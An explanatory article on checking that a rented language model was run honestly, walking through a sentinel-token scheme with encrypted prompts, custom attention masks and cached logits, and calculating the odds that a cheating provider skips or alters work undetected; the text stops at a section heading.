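# Checking a remote language model with hidden test tokens: sentinel tokens, encrypted prompts and cached logits

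## The problem: paying for a model you cannot see run

Verifiable inference is the part of computer security that deals with checking rented AI models. ("Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it.) A user pays to send a prompt to a provider, which runs the model on its own hardware and may cheat. The user wants evidence that the provider ran the promised model on that prompt and returned the true result. Existing checks range from statistical tests on the returned text to full mathematical proofs, which are still very slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that takes less computation, for users who already encrypt their prompts. These users can hide a few test tokens among the real ones and compare the model's outputs at those positions with stored correct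 values.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of a model that people have reason to rent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, on Hugging Face in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), it has more parameters than any other "open-weight" model, meaning one whose weights can be downloaded. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 8-bit precision. At one byte each, the weights alone fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop machine has. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

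Anyone can download the weights, so other companies can rent the model out too. Such a company could round every parameter to 4 bits, which halves the memory needed, or load a different model a tenth of the size. Either way, the user would get fluent text under the name Kimi K3.1 Pro and pay the same price.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use the term model substitution for a provider running a different model from the one it sells. In their example, a provider sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs Llama-3.1-70B, which has less than a fifth of the parameters, or a quantized copy, with its numbers rounded to fewer bits. Providers usually do this to save money, though one might also reroute requests from an overloaded model without intending to deceive anyone. Users are harmed in both cases, because researchers may attribute results to a model they did not test,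 and rounding or retraining may change a model's safety behaviour without anyone noticing.

Whether a hosted model counts as "compressed" depends on the official release, and Moonshot already ships Kimi K3.1 Pro as an 8-bit model. Labels giving the number format help a little. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and its documentation page *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists formats from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, but also allows "unknown". Willison has remarked that even a known format may not be enough to predict how a hosted model will perform.

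Users get little besides the text of the reply. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that only seven returned any token probabilities, and none returned more than the top 20. Users can send test questions with known answers, but a provider can keep a list of well-known test prompts, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. A test that the provider can recognise is close to useless against this filtering. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) ranks it as the second of three levels of cheating, above silent substitution and below active imitation of the genuine model's answers.

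### From prompt to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the steps for the transformer, the standard design. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. A stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks then transforms these lists, with one column of computation per token. The final list at the top of each column is called the hidden state. One more matrix multiplication turns it into logits, which are raw scores, one for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which the server uses to pick the next token. One run of the model over a sequence of tokens is called a forward pass.

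A language model produces logits at every position, including those inside the prompt. For *n* tokens, the output is a table with *n* rows and one column per vocabulary entry, as Ontario Tech University's *Foundations of Transformer-Based Language Modeling* explains. With a 200-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 20 million numbers. Ordinary text generation needs only the last row, because the other rows predict tokens that the user has already typed. But those other rows also depend on the model's weights, so they can be used as evidence of which model ran.

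The columns exchange information through attention. In each block the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it scores each token *j* that *i* may draw on,

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the result for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors under those weights.

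A grid of ones and zeros, the attention mask, determines which pairs of tokens count. For a four-token text the standard mask looks like this, with a row for each token the model is updating and a column for each token it may draw on:

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **down** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

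Normally, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but a user can change this pattern. If the user sets the attention mask to zero between tokens from different texts and numbers each text's positions separately, a single forward pass can process two unrelated texts independently. Test tokens can therefore sit in the middle of a real prompt without changing the real answer.

A model writes its reply one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. Under the standard causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so a server stores them in a key-value cache and runs the computation only for the newest token. This saves much computation on long replies. The key-value cache is separate from the logit cache in Pal and colleagues' proposal, which is a stored table of test sequences and their correct logits.

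### Keeping the prompt from the provider

An ordinary provider can read every prompt it receives. Private inference means running a model on an input that the provider cannot read. Pal and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into four families.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute any function on data it cannot read. The user encrypts the prompt, the server does its arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result, which matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the plain numbers. However, *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts FHE for full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

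Secure multiparty computation (SMPC) splits the data among several servers. A 7 in the input might become 5,012 on one server and −5,005 on another, so each holds only a random-looking number. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around, which makes each share on its own uniformly random. The servers can add shares without exchanging messages, but other steps require communication, and *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) singles out non-linear functions such as softmax as very resource-intensive under both SMPC and FHE. If all the servers pool their shares, they can recover the data.

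An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a chip whose memory only the program inside it can read. The chip can also sign a statement of what code it loaded, which is called attestation. Pal and colleagues put the typical slowdown from running a language model in an enclave at only 5 to 10%. But the user has to trust the chip's maker and worry about side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect evidence such as how long a computation takes.

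The fourth family, statistical scrambling, includes schemes that shuffle the numbers inside the model's vectors or spread the tokens over several servers so that no single server has enough to reconstruct the text. Some run at close to normal speed. The designers use experiments to argue that the scrambling is hard to undo, which is weaker support than the mathematics behind FHE and SMPC. People build these schemes anyway because the alternatives are slow. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the cryptographic methods as still "far from practical".

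### What a check has to establish

Verifying a rented model means establishing that the returned output is the result of a correct forward pass of the requested model on the user's prompt. A check's soundness error is the chance that a cheating provider passes, and its completeness error is the chance that an honest provider fails. Either error is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, a check that accepts everything never fails an honest provider.

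In practice, an honest server can fail the check because graphics processors do not give exactly the same logits every time. The order of additions can change with the number of requests the server handles at once, which changes the rounding. A user who compares logits therefore has to allow some tolerance, and if the tolerance is too wide, a slightly altered model passes the check.

Repeated checks change the effect of both errors. With a completeness error of 1% per reply, an honest provider has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 replies. Repetition also makes cheating easier to catch. A cheat who passes each check with probability one half has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent checks. So a weak check can still deter someone who cheats all the time, but it does much less against someone who cheats once, on a reply that matters.

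A soundness error also applies only to a particular set of cheating strategies. If experimenters alter a model in six ways and their check catches all six, they have learned about only those six. The main reason to want a proof is that it can cover every strategy a provider could feasibly carry out.

The strongest tool of that kind is the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. It shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else, so a company could prove that it ran its secret weights without publishing them. Pal and colleagues describe such proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference for language models. Their example is zkLLM, a 2024 proof system that needs 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of Llama-2-13B, when the pass itself takes milliseconds. These proofs also don't hide the prompt from the provider, who normally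 has to read it to run the model.

### Who may cheat, and what they can see

Pal and colleagues use a threat model, a statement of who might attack and what they can do, with two parties: a user and a provider. The user wants to run a known model on a prompt but lacks the hardware, and also does the checking. The provider may do anything, including running another model, computing only part of the prompt, or returning random numbers. They do not consider attacks by outsiders.

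The check assumes that the model's weights are public. A trusted party can therefore run the genuine model in advance and record the correct answers to any number of tests, so comparing the provider's answers with them later takes little computation. But the provider has the same weights, so it can compute the correct answer to any test it identifies. The assumption also excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT.

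Finally, the provider cannot read the prompt. Pal and colleagues require computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible amount of computing lets the provider tell the encryption of one input from that of another. FHE offers this, and so does SMPC as long as the servers do not all collude. An enclave relies on a hardware barrier instead, and statistical scrambling offers no such guarantee, so the security argument does not automatically apply to either.

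The main intended setting is decentralized inference, where anybody with spare computing power can sell it to strangers with little vetting. Assuming that a provider may do anything is probably too pessimistic for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it is still the right assumption for a check that is supposed to replace trust.

Encryption alone does not prove that the provider ran the right model, because a wrong result decrypts just as a correct one does. Suppose a user encrypts the number 5 under FHE and asks a server to double it, but the server triples it. The user decrypts 15, and nothing about the ciphertext reveals the error. Similarly, a provider can run an encrypted prompt through a smaller model with the same vocabulary, and the user will decrypt a table of logits with the expected shape.

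SMPC in its usual form has the same gap. Its guarantees assume "honest-but-curious" servers, which follow their instructions but try to learn what they can. Pal and colleagues call this assumption rather unrealistic. Enclaves are a partial exception, because attestation gives the user some evidence of which program is running. But the chip usually produces the attestation only once, at start-up, and the user has to trust whoever signed it.

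Encryption does stop the provider from recognising a test. The filtering provider that Cai and colleagues describe has to read each prompt before deciding whether to answer it honestly. If a user mixes test tokens into an encrypted prompt, the provider sees only ciphertext and cannot limit its honest work to the tests. If the idea holds, it must do all the work honestly. The idea fails if the provider can skip or alter part of the computation in a way that usually leaves the tests intact, which is a serious possibility with a handful of test tokens among hundreds of real ones.

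## How the sentinel check works

Pal and colleagues propose two versions of their check. Protocol 1 uses only test tokens, which they call sentinel tokens. Protocol 2 also adds noise to the real tokens. Protocol 1 has three algorithms: one builds the logit cache, one prepares and sends the prompt, and one checks the result.

To make each cache entry, a trusted party draws *K* tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, runs the genuine model using only those tokens as input, and stores the logits at all *K* positions. In experiments, Pal and colleagues set *K* to 3 and drew 50,000 sequences per model. The sequences are gibberish, such as "glacier invoice of". Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 entries allows about two quadrillion three-token sequences, so the cache holds a tiny sample of them.

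A sequence of several sentinel tokens tests more of the model than a single token can, because the model's query and key weights affect the output only from the second token onward. The first token attends only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of one whatever its score is. If the check used only one token, a provider could replace the query and key weights with zeros without changing the logits.

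### Inserting the sentinels

For each request, the user picks a random cache entry and inserts its *K* tokens at random places among the *N* tokens of the prompt. This gives an augmented prompt of *N* + *K* tokens. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat down" and the cache entry is "glacier invoice", with *K* = 2 to keep the example small. If the random places are the second and fifth of six, the augmented prompt reads "The glacier cat sat invoice down".

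The user then expands the attention mask. Starting from the ordinary 4 by 4 mask for the prompt, the user adds a row and a column of zeros for each sentinel, then writes a one wherever a sentinel may attend to itself or to an earlier sentinel:

| | The | *glacier* | cat | sat | *invoice* | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ***glacier*** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
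| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ***invoice*** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **down** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each real token's row has zeros in both sentinel columns, and each sentinel's row has zeros in every real-token column. Deleting the sentinels' rows and columns leaves the original mask for "The cat sat down", while deleting the real tokens' rows and columns leaves the 2 by 2 mask that the trusted party used for the cache.

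A zero in the mask removes a token's influence. The model replaces the score of a blocked pair with minus infinity before softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. In the first block, the new vector for "down" is therefore a weighted sum over only "The", "cat", "sat" and "down", with the same weights as if the sentinels were absent. The other operations in a block work on one column at a time, so the sentinels don't affect the real columns in the first block. The same argument applies to every later block, so the logits after "down" match those for the plain prompt, apart from rounding.

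Engineers already use this kind of mask to process several texts in one pass. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) applies it in training, and *Prepacking* (Zhao, Israel et al., 2024) uses it to process many users' prompts together. Prepacking produces exactly the same key-value caches as processing the prompts separately.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts"), may be an exception. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out in *DiFR* (2025) that when experts have limited capacity, a token's route can depend on which other tokens the server is processing. A sentinel could then change which experts process a real token, even though neither token attends to the other. Servers that don't limit expert capacity avoid this problem.

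### Numbering the positions

The sentinel tokens need the right position numbers, as well as the mask, to reproduce the cached logits. Attention scores don't depend on where a token's column stands, so the model gets word order from a position number attached to each token. By default, a server would number the six tokens from 1 to 6, making "glacier" number 2 and "invoice" number 5. The trusted party computed the cache entry with them numbered 1 and 2, so the logits would differ and an honest provider would fail the check. The real tokens would be numbered 1, 3, 4 and 6 instead of 1 to 4, which could also change the answer.

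The user therefore has to supply the numbers:

| | The | *glacier* | cat | sat | *invoice* | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position number** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues do the same and call it "restart positional encoding". Pal and colleagues leave the position numbers out of their three algorithms but include "position identifiers" in their list of what the user sends.

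### Encrypting, running and comparing

The user encrypts the token embeddings, the mask and the position numbers. The mask and position numbers need as much protection as the words, because anyone who can read either table above can pick out the sentinels.

Hiding the mask slows the computation, because a server that cannot read the mask cannot skip the work that the mask would cancel. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) runs the language model GPT-2 small under FHE with the standard causal mask, which is not hidden from the server, so the server can skip this work. For one generated token, this saves 1,728 of 11,751 "bootstraps", the slow refresh operations that take up most of the running time.

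The user sends little data for short prompts. Pal and colleagues give the amount as *b*(*L*² + 8*L* + 15) bytes, where *L* is the length of the augmented prompt and *b* is the number of bytes per number. The squared term comes from the mask. For 128 prompt tokens, three sentinels and four bytes per number, the total is about 73 kilobytes, before any expansion from encryption.

The provider runs the forward pass on the encrypted data and returns encrypted logits for every position, because it does not know which positions the user will check. The returned data is much larger than the request. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the logits for 131 positions take up about 67 megabytes before encryption, compared with half a megabyte for the last position alone.

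After decrypting the logits, the user looks up the sentinels' rows and compares each with the cache. The comparison uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

error at sentinel *i* = Σᵥ | returned logit(*i*, *v*) − cached logit(*i*, *v*) |

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, with a three-word vocabulary, cached logits of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 and returned logits of 2.1, −1.0 and 0.3 give an error of 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the error at any sentinel exceeds a set tolerance, the user rejects the reply. Otherwise, the user takes the logits at the last real token and picks the next word from them.

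Pal and colleagues recommend a tolerance between 15 and 20, based on distances they measured over all three sentinels together. This is strict, because it allows an average difference of at most about 0.00005 per logit across three rows of 128,256 logits. However, their third algorithm applies the tolerance to each sentinel separately, which makes the same number up to three times looser.

### Building and trusting the cache

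The check depends on the cached logits being correct. If a dishonest party fills the cache with logits from a cheaper model, a provider running that model will pass every time and an honest provider will fail. The user cannot detect this without running the model. Pal and colleagues therefore require a trusted party to build the cache. They write that this party would ideally also publish a proof of correctness, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

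Computing the logits for a cache of 50,000 three-token sequences takes 150,000 tokens of ordinary inference. This would cost about 30 cents at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is $2 per million input tokens.

The proof would take far longer. Pal and colleagues ran the proof system zkLLM on one A100 graphics processor and needed about 370 seconds to prove a forward pass of Llama-2-7B over 128 tokens. At that speed, proving 50,000 entries one by one would take about 214 days. A prover could cut this to about five days by packing 42 three-token sequences into each pass, using the same kind of mask as above.

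There is good evidence that packing several requests into one proof saves time. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, find that proving time depends mainly on the model's weights and very little on the number of tokens. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They also packed twelve requests into one proof, which was 6.5 times faster than making twelve separate proofs.

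Newer systems are faster still. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves about 86 tokens per minute for Google's Gemma 3. At that rate, 150,000 tokens would take about 29 hours. This is only a rough guide, because DeepProve certifies the words a model produces, while a cache needs certified logits. Still, a few days of computing is reasonable for a one-time job, particularly as a single cache can serve every user and provider of the same model.

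A bigger difficulty is that these proof systems run the model in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, while graphics processors normally use floating-point numbers. In Lim and Yong's tests, the fixed-point model and the floating-point original agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time. Logits that differ enough to change the top token that often would almost certainly fail a tolerance of 20. A check against a proved cache would then reject honest providers unless their private inference used the same fixed-point arithmetic.

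Spot checks are probably the more practical safeguard. Because the weights and cache are public, any university or company with suitable hardware can recompute a few hundred random entries and publish the result. If 5% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Users would still have to trust a checker, but they could choose among several independent ones.

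### Storing the cache, or fetching one entry

The cache is too large for many users to keep. Pal and colleagues do not give its size, but storing 4-byte logits for 128,256 vocabulary tokens at three positions takes about 1.5 megabytes per cache entry, or about 77 gigabytes for 50,000 entries. Each additional model needs its own cache.

The builder could shrink the cache by storing hidden states, from which the user can compute the logits with one matrix multiplication. Llama 3.2 1B has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so its cache would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Fingerprinting schemes store even less. *TOPLOC* (2025) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 generated tokens, because it keeps just the largest values from the model's last layer. Keeping only the largest values might also work for a cache, though checking fewer numbers could miss small changes to a model.

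Alternatively, the user could download a single entry from a public server before each request. This is convenient, but the server sees which entry the user takes. If the provider runs that server or can watch the traffic, it learns the sentinel sequence and can look up the correct logits. Only the sentinels' positions remain secret, and that may not be enough. With three sentinels, the provider could return the first sentinel's logits throughout the first third of the positions, the second's throughout the middle third and the third's throughout the last third. For a long prompt, the chance that exactly one sentinel falls in each third is 3!/3³, or about 22%, so the provider would pass that share of checks without running the genuine model. It could also fill the final position with a cheaper model's output, at almost no extra risk, so that the user still gets a plausible next word.

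A user can avoid the leak by downloading many entries at once. A batch of 1,000 takes 1.5 gigabytes, and the download reveals only that the sentinels come from that batch. The user can also reuse the batch for later requests because encryption hides the repetition.

Another solution is private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a record without revealing which one. The server has to scan its whole database for each query, because skipping any record would show that the user did not want it. These scans have become fast. *VIPIR* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scans 64 gibibytes in about 33 milliseconds on one graphics processor. A 77-gigabyte cache is slightly larger, at about 72 gibibytes, but storing each logit in two bytes would bring it well under that size. However, a 1.5-megabyte entry may span many records and so need many queries.

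### Generating a reply while the user is offline

Each round gives the user only one new token. For a longer reply, the user appends that token to the text, builds a new augmented prompt with fresh sentinel positions, encrypts it and sends it again. In this form of the protocol, the provider has to reprocess the entire text for every token.

A key-value cache would save most of that work. When Kanpak and Unat added an encrypted one, the time per generated token fell from 1,331 to 544 seconds. But the cache would also weaken the check, because the provider would compute only the new columns at each step. With three new sentinels and one new real token, a provider that skips one of the four columns at random has a one-in-four chance of skipping the real token and still computing every sentinel.

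The user also has to stay online throughout, which can mean hours under FHE. Kanpak and Unat estimate 4.72 hours for 16 tokens with GPT-2 small. Pal and colleagues therefore describe a version without per-step interaction, which changes the three things the user does at each step.

The user can save the logits from every pass and check all the sentinels in one batch at the end. If one of ten passes fails, the user concludes that the provider cheated.

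The user chooses the sentinels' positions for every pass in advance, up to the maximum length of the reply, and sends them encrypted. The provider uses them to build each augmented prompt and mask under encryption. For each pass, the user must draw the positions from the full length the text will have by then. If they all fell within the original prompt, the provider would know that no later position contains a sentinel, and it could return wrong logits for all the newly generated words.

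The ordinary sentinel check will catch a provider that builds these inputs incorrectly, as Pal and colleagues argue, but only if the error affects the sentinels. A provider could drop a word from the real prompt without changing the sentinels' logits, because the mask separates the sentinels from the real tokens.

A more serious problem arises if the sentinels arrive as a separate ciphertext for the provider to insert, because the provider then knows which ciphertext contains the test, even though it cannot read it. It could run the genuine model on those three tokens alone, run a cheaper model on everything else, and use the encrypted positions to merge the two sets of logits, and all the sentinels would match. The user could instead send the original prompt with the sentinels already in place, but the provider would still know which ciphertexts hold the words generated since then. Pal and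 colleagues do not specify the format in enough detail to rule this attack out, so the offline version looks clearly weaker than the interactive one.

Finally, the provider has to choose each next token without seeing it. Kanpak and Unat built the first system that does this under FHE on a GPU server. It finds the highest logit under encryption and produces an encrypted list with a one at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the token's encrypted embedding, which the server writes into the next slot of the text. The slots in their system are public, so their time of 544 seconds per token does not include the extra work that secret sentinel positions would require.

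### Checking how the provider picks each token

In the interactive version, the user picks every token from the decrypted logits, but in the offline version the provider picks them. Correct sentinel logits are no evidence that the provider picked the tokens properly. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same gap in schemes such as *TOPLOC* that fingerprint a model's internal state. A provider could write any text, run the genuine model on it afterwards, and submit perfect fingerprints.

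Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so a user who has the logits for every step can easily check afterwards whether each token was the top one. A strict check would sometimes reject an honest provider's output, though, because encrypted arithmetic is approximate. Kanpak and Unat report that their encrypted selection can return the runner-up when the two highest logits are close. The check should therefore accept a token whose logit is within a small margin of the top.

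Most chat services choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. This is harder to check because a provider can always claim that an unlikely token came up by chance. Pal and colleagues argue that providers have little reason to lie, because cheating on this step saves almost no computation. But a provider might have motives other than saving money, such as steering answers towards an advertiser's product. Honest providers also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

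A shared random seed closes most of this gap. Karvonen and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max method, which many inference programs already use for random sampling. The program generates a random number *g* for each vocabulary entry from the seed, then picks the entry with the highest value of

logit + *T* × *g*

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose "mat" has a logit of 2.0 and "rug" has 1.5, the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and *T* is 1. Then "rug" wins by 2.4 to 2.1, and a provider that returns "mat" has broken the rule. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the verifier reran the model with the same seed and got the same token more than 98% of the time. A user of the sentinel check would not even have to rerun the model, because the provider has already returned the logits. The user should choose the seed, however, since a provider could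 try many seeds until the token it wanted came out on top.

The seed method also works with encrypted inference. The random numbers contain no information about the prompt, so the server can add them unencrypted to the encrypted logits and then search for the maximum, as in greedy decoding. Some services also use nucleus sampling, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) give a method for this under homomorphic encryption in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*.

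Pal and colleagues suggest a small zero-knowledge proof for each sampling step. They expect this to add little work because sampling takes far less computation than the forward pass. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes sampling in a larger proof system, in which the provider commits in advance to a sampling rule and a secret key. The proof covers only a random selection of the generated tokens. At the default settings, a provider could break the rule on just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the whole proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Agreeing on a seed with the provider is simpler for users who can do so, because they can then check every token with one addition per vocabulary entry.

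## What can be calculated and proved about hidden tests

A provider that cannot break the encryption can still try to guess the two secrets the sentinel check depends on: which cache entry the user picked, and where in the prompt the user inserted the sentinel tokens. Counting the possibilities gives the odds of guessing either one, and also the odds for a provider that does only part of the work. A proof can cover all ways of cheating at once, while each of these calculations covers only one. Cryptographers published proofs for closely related schemes in 2009 and 2010.

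### Guessing the secrets

If the user picks uniformly from a cache of |*C*| entries, the provider has a 1/|*C*| chance of guessing the right sequence. For the 50,000 entries in the experiments by Pal and colleagues, that is 0.002%. The provider's chance of passing is lower, because it must also return each sentinel's logits at the right position. Placing one set of logits in each third of a long prompt works about 22% of the time, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 225,000. If the provider has watched the user download a batch of 1,000 entries, it has only 1,000 sequences to choose from, and its chance rises to about 1 in 4,500.

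A provider that guesses the positions doesn't need to know the tokens. It can run the genuine model on the *K* encrypted columns that hold the sentinels and return anything at all for the others. Because of the mask, the sentinels' logits come out right without the rest of the prompt. With *N* prompt tokens, the chance of guessing every position is

1 / C(*N* + *K*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For three sentinels, C(*N* + 3, 3) equals (*N* + 3)(*N* + 2)(*N* + 1)/6.

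A 14-token prompt gives 17 × 16 × 15 / 6 = 680 arrangements, so the chance of guessing the right one is about 0.15%. Pal and colleagues put it at less than 0.1%, but it falls that low only for prompts of at least 17 tokens. A 100-token prompt gives 176,851 arrangements and a chance of about 5.7 in a million, while they write roughly one in a million. These slips don't affect their conclusion that exact guessing is hopeless for prompts of ordinary length.

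### Skipping part of the work

A more sensible cheat runs the genuine model on some columns, chosen at random, and fills in the rest with a cheaper model's output. Pal and colleagues call this a subset attack. If the provider computes *m* of the *N* + *K* columns correctly, it passes when all *K* sentinels are among those *m*. There are C(*m*, *K*) ways for that to happen, out of C(*N* + *K*, *K*) arrangements in total, so

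chance of passing = C(*m*, *K*) / C(*N* + *K*, *K*)

Pal and colleagues work out only the case where the provider skips a single column. The rest of this table applies the formula to a 100-token prompt with three sentinels:

| Columns computed correctly, of 103 | Share of the work skipped | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1% | 97% |
| 93 | 10% | 73% |
| 77 | 25% | 41% |
| 52 | 50% | 12.5% |
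| 26 | 75% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.07% |

With three sentinels, a provider's chance of escaping detection on one forward pass, which yields one token, is roughly the cube of the share of columns it computes. A provider that skips half the columns on every pass has about a 1.6% chance of escaping detection over two passes and about a one-in-a-billion chance over ten.

So the check is a good deterrent against providers that want to save money. Pal and colleagues don't work out the economics, but suppose the user refuses to pay for any pass that fails the check. A provider that skips half the columns saves half the cost of the pass but loses the whole fee 87.5% of the time. Skipping one column saves 1% of the cost and loses the fee 3% of the time. If the fee at least covers the cost of an honest pass, the provider loses more than it saves, on average, in every row of the table.

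The attack also requires an encryption method that lets the provider process some columns without processing the others. SMPC allows this because the servers hold separate shares for each token. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using Protocol 1 on its own with SMPC. To counter the subset attack, their Protocol 2 marks every real token with noise.

### Changing a single word

A provider that wants to change an answer is much more likely to avoid detection than one that wants to save money. It can tamper with a single column, and it passes unless that column holds a sentinel. The chance of passing is *N*/(*N* + *K*), which is 100/103, or 97%, for a 100-token prompt with three sentinels. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that tampering with one column saves the provider very little computation.

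A provider may cheat to please an advertiser, even if cheating saves no computation. The user reads the next word from the logits at the last real token, which is in the last column unless a sentinel landed there. Under FHE, the provider can run the genuine model on everything, then replace the last column's logits with ones it has encrypted itself to favour a particular word. The provider passes the check 97% of the time, and whenever it passes, the user accepts the word it chose.

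Doing this for every word is riskier. For a 100-token reply to a 100-token prompt, the text grows from 100 to 199 tokens, and the chance of surviving all the checks is

100/103 × 101/104 × 102/105 × 103/106 × … × 199/202

The 103 on top of the fourth fraction cancels the 103 at the bottom of the first, and the later fractions cancel in the same way, leaving (100 × 101 × 102) / (200 × 201 × 202), or about 12.7%. This figure follows from Pal and colleagues' formula but does not appear in their paper. For a 1,000-token prompt, the same calculation gives 75%, so the check is weaker for long prompts.

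The calculation also assumes that the user draws new sentinel positions for every pass. If the user reused the same positions, a column that was safe to alter in one pass would be safe in every pass, and the provider's chance of going undetected would stay at 97%.

But a provider often needs to alter only one word. The model continues from whatever text it receives, so if the provider changes "safe" to "unsafe", the genuine model will probably write the justification without further tampering, and every later check will pass. A provider that altered one word for each of 1,000 users would cause about 29 failed checks. Each would affect a different user, who might well attribute it to a technical fault.

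Adding sentinels helps against skipping but not much against tampering. With ten sentinels instead of three, a provider that skips half the columns passes 0.06% of the time, while one that alters a single column still passes 91% of the time. Reducing that 91% to 50% takes as many sentinels as real tokens, which doubles the length of the input, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 sentinels for every real token.

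Shuffling the columns may be a defence that needs less computation. Pal and colleagues keep the real tokens in their original order, but the encrypted position numbers and mask already give the model the word order. The user could therefore send all 103 columns in random order with almost no extra computation, and the provider would not know which one holds the last real token. The provider's best strategy would then be to overwrite about a quarter of the columns at random. That would hit the last real token and miss all three sentinels about 11% of the time, and the user would catch the provider in about 59% of attempts. Shuffling does not stop a provider that is satisfied with dropping a random word from the prompt. It may also fail against one that can use the encrypted position numbers to find the last token without decrypting them.

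These odds all hold only if the provider's choice of columns has nothing to do with where the sentinels are. That is obviously true if the provider picks columns at random, but it needs a proof if the provider does arithmetic on the ciphertexts, because the effect of the tampering could then depend on what each ciphertext contains.

### An earlier way to get correctness from secrecy

Pal and colleagues write that researchers have rarely studied the connection between privacy and verification. The closest earlier work they name is MPC-in-the-Head, a 2007 technique in which a prover simulates all the parties of an SMPC protocol and lets the verifier inspect some of them. They do not cite two papers that are even closer to the sentinel check.

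*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) gives a way to outsource any function to an untrusted server and check the result. It uses a garbled circuit, a technique from the 1980s. The user first writes the function as a circuit of logic gates, then assigns each wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Only the user knows which key is which.

Choi, Katz and colleagues describe the check in *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*. The user sends the garbled circuit to the server once, in advance. Later, the user sends one key for each input wire, matching the bits of the input. The server works through the circuit to get one key for each output wire and sends these keys back. The user accepts only if every returned key is one of the two valid keys for its wire. Working through the circuit reveals nothing about the other valid key for each output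 wire, so the server would have to guess a long random number to change a 0 to a 1.

This works for only one input. A second input would give the server both keys for some of the input wires, which it could combine into inputs the user never chose. Gennaro and colleagues solved this with FHE. The user encrypts the input keys under a new FHE key each time, and the server evaluates the garbled circuit under encryption. The server never sees the wire keys, so the user can reuse the circuit.

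The user's checking time depends only on the length of the output, but preparing the garbled circuit takes about as much work as evaluating the function, so someone who lacks the hardware to run a language model would also struggle to garble one. Choi and colleagues report that other cryptographers found a flaw in the proof for the case where someone chooses the inputs after seeing the garbled circuit. The scheme is provably sound under standard assumptions if the inputs are fixed in advance. Otherwise, the proof needs an extra assumption about garbled circuits.

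### Four steps to a reusable hidden test

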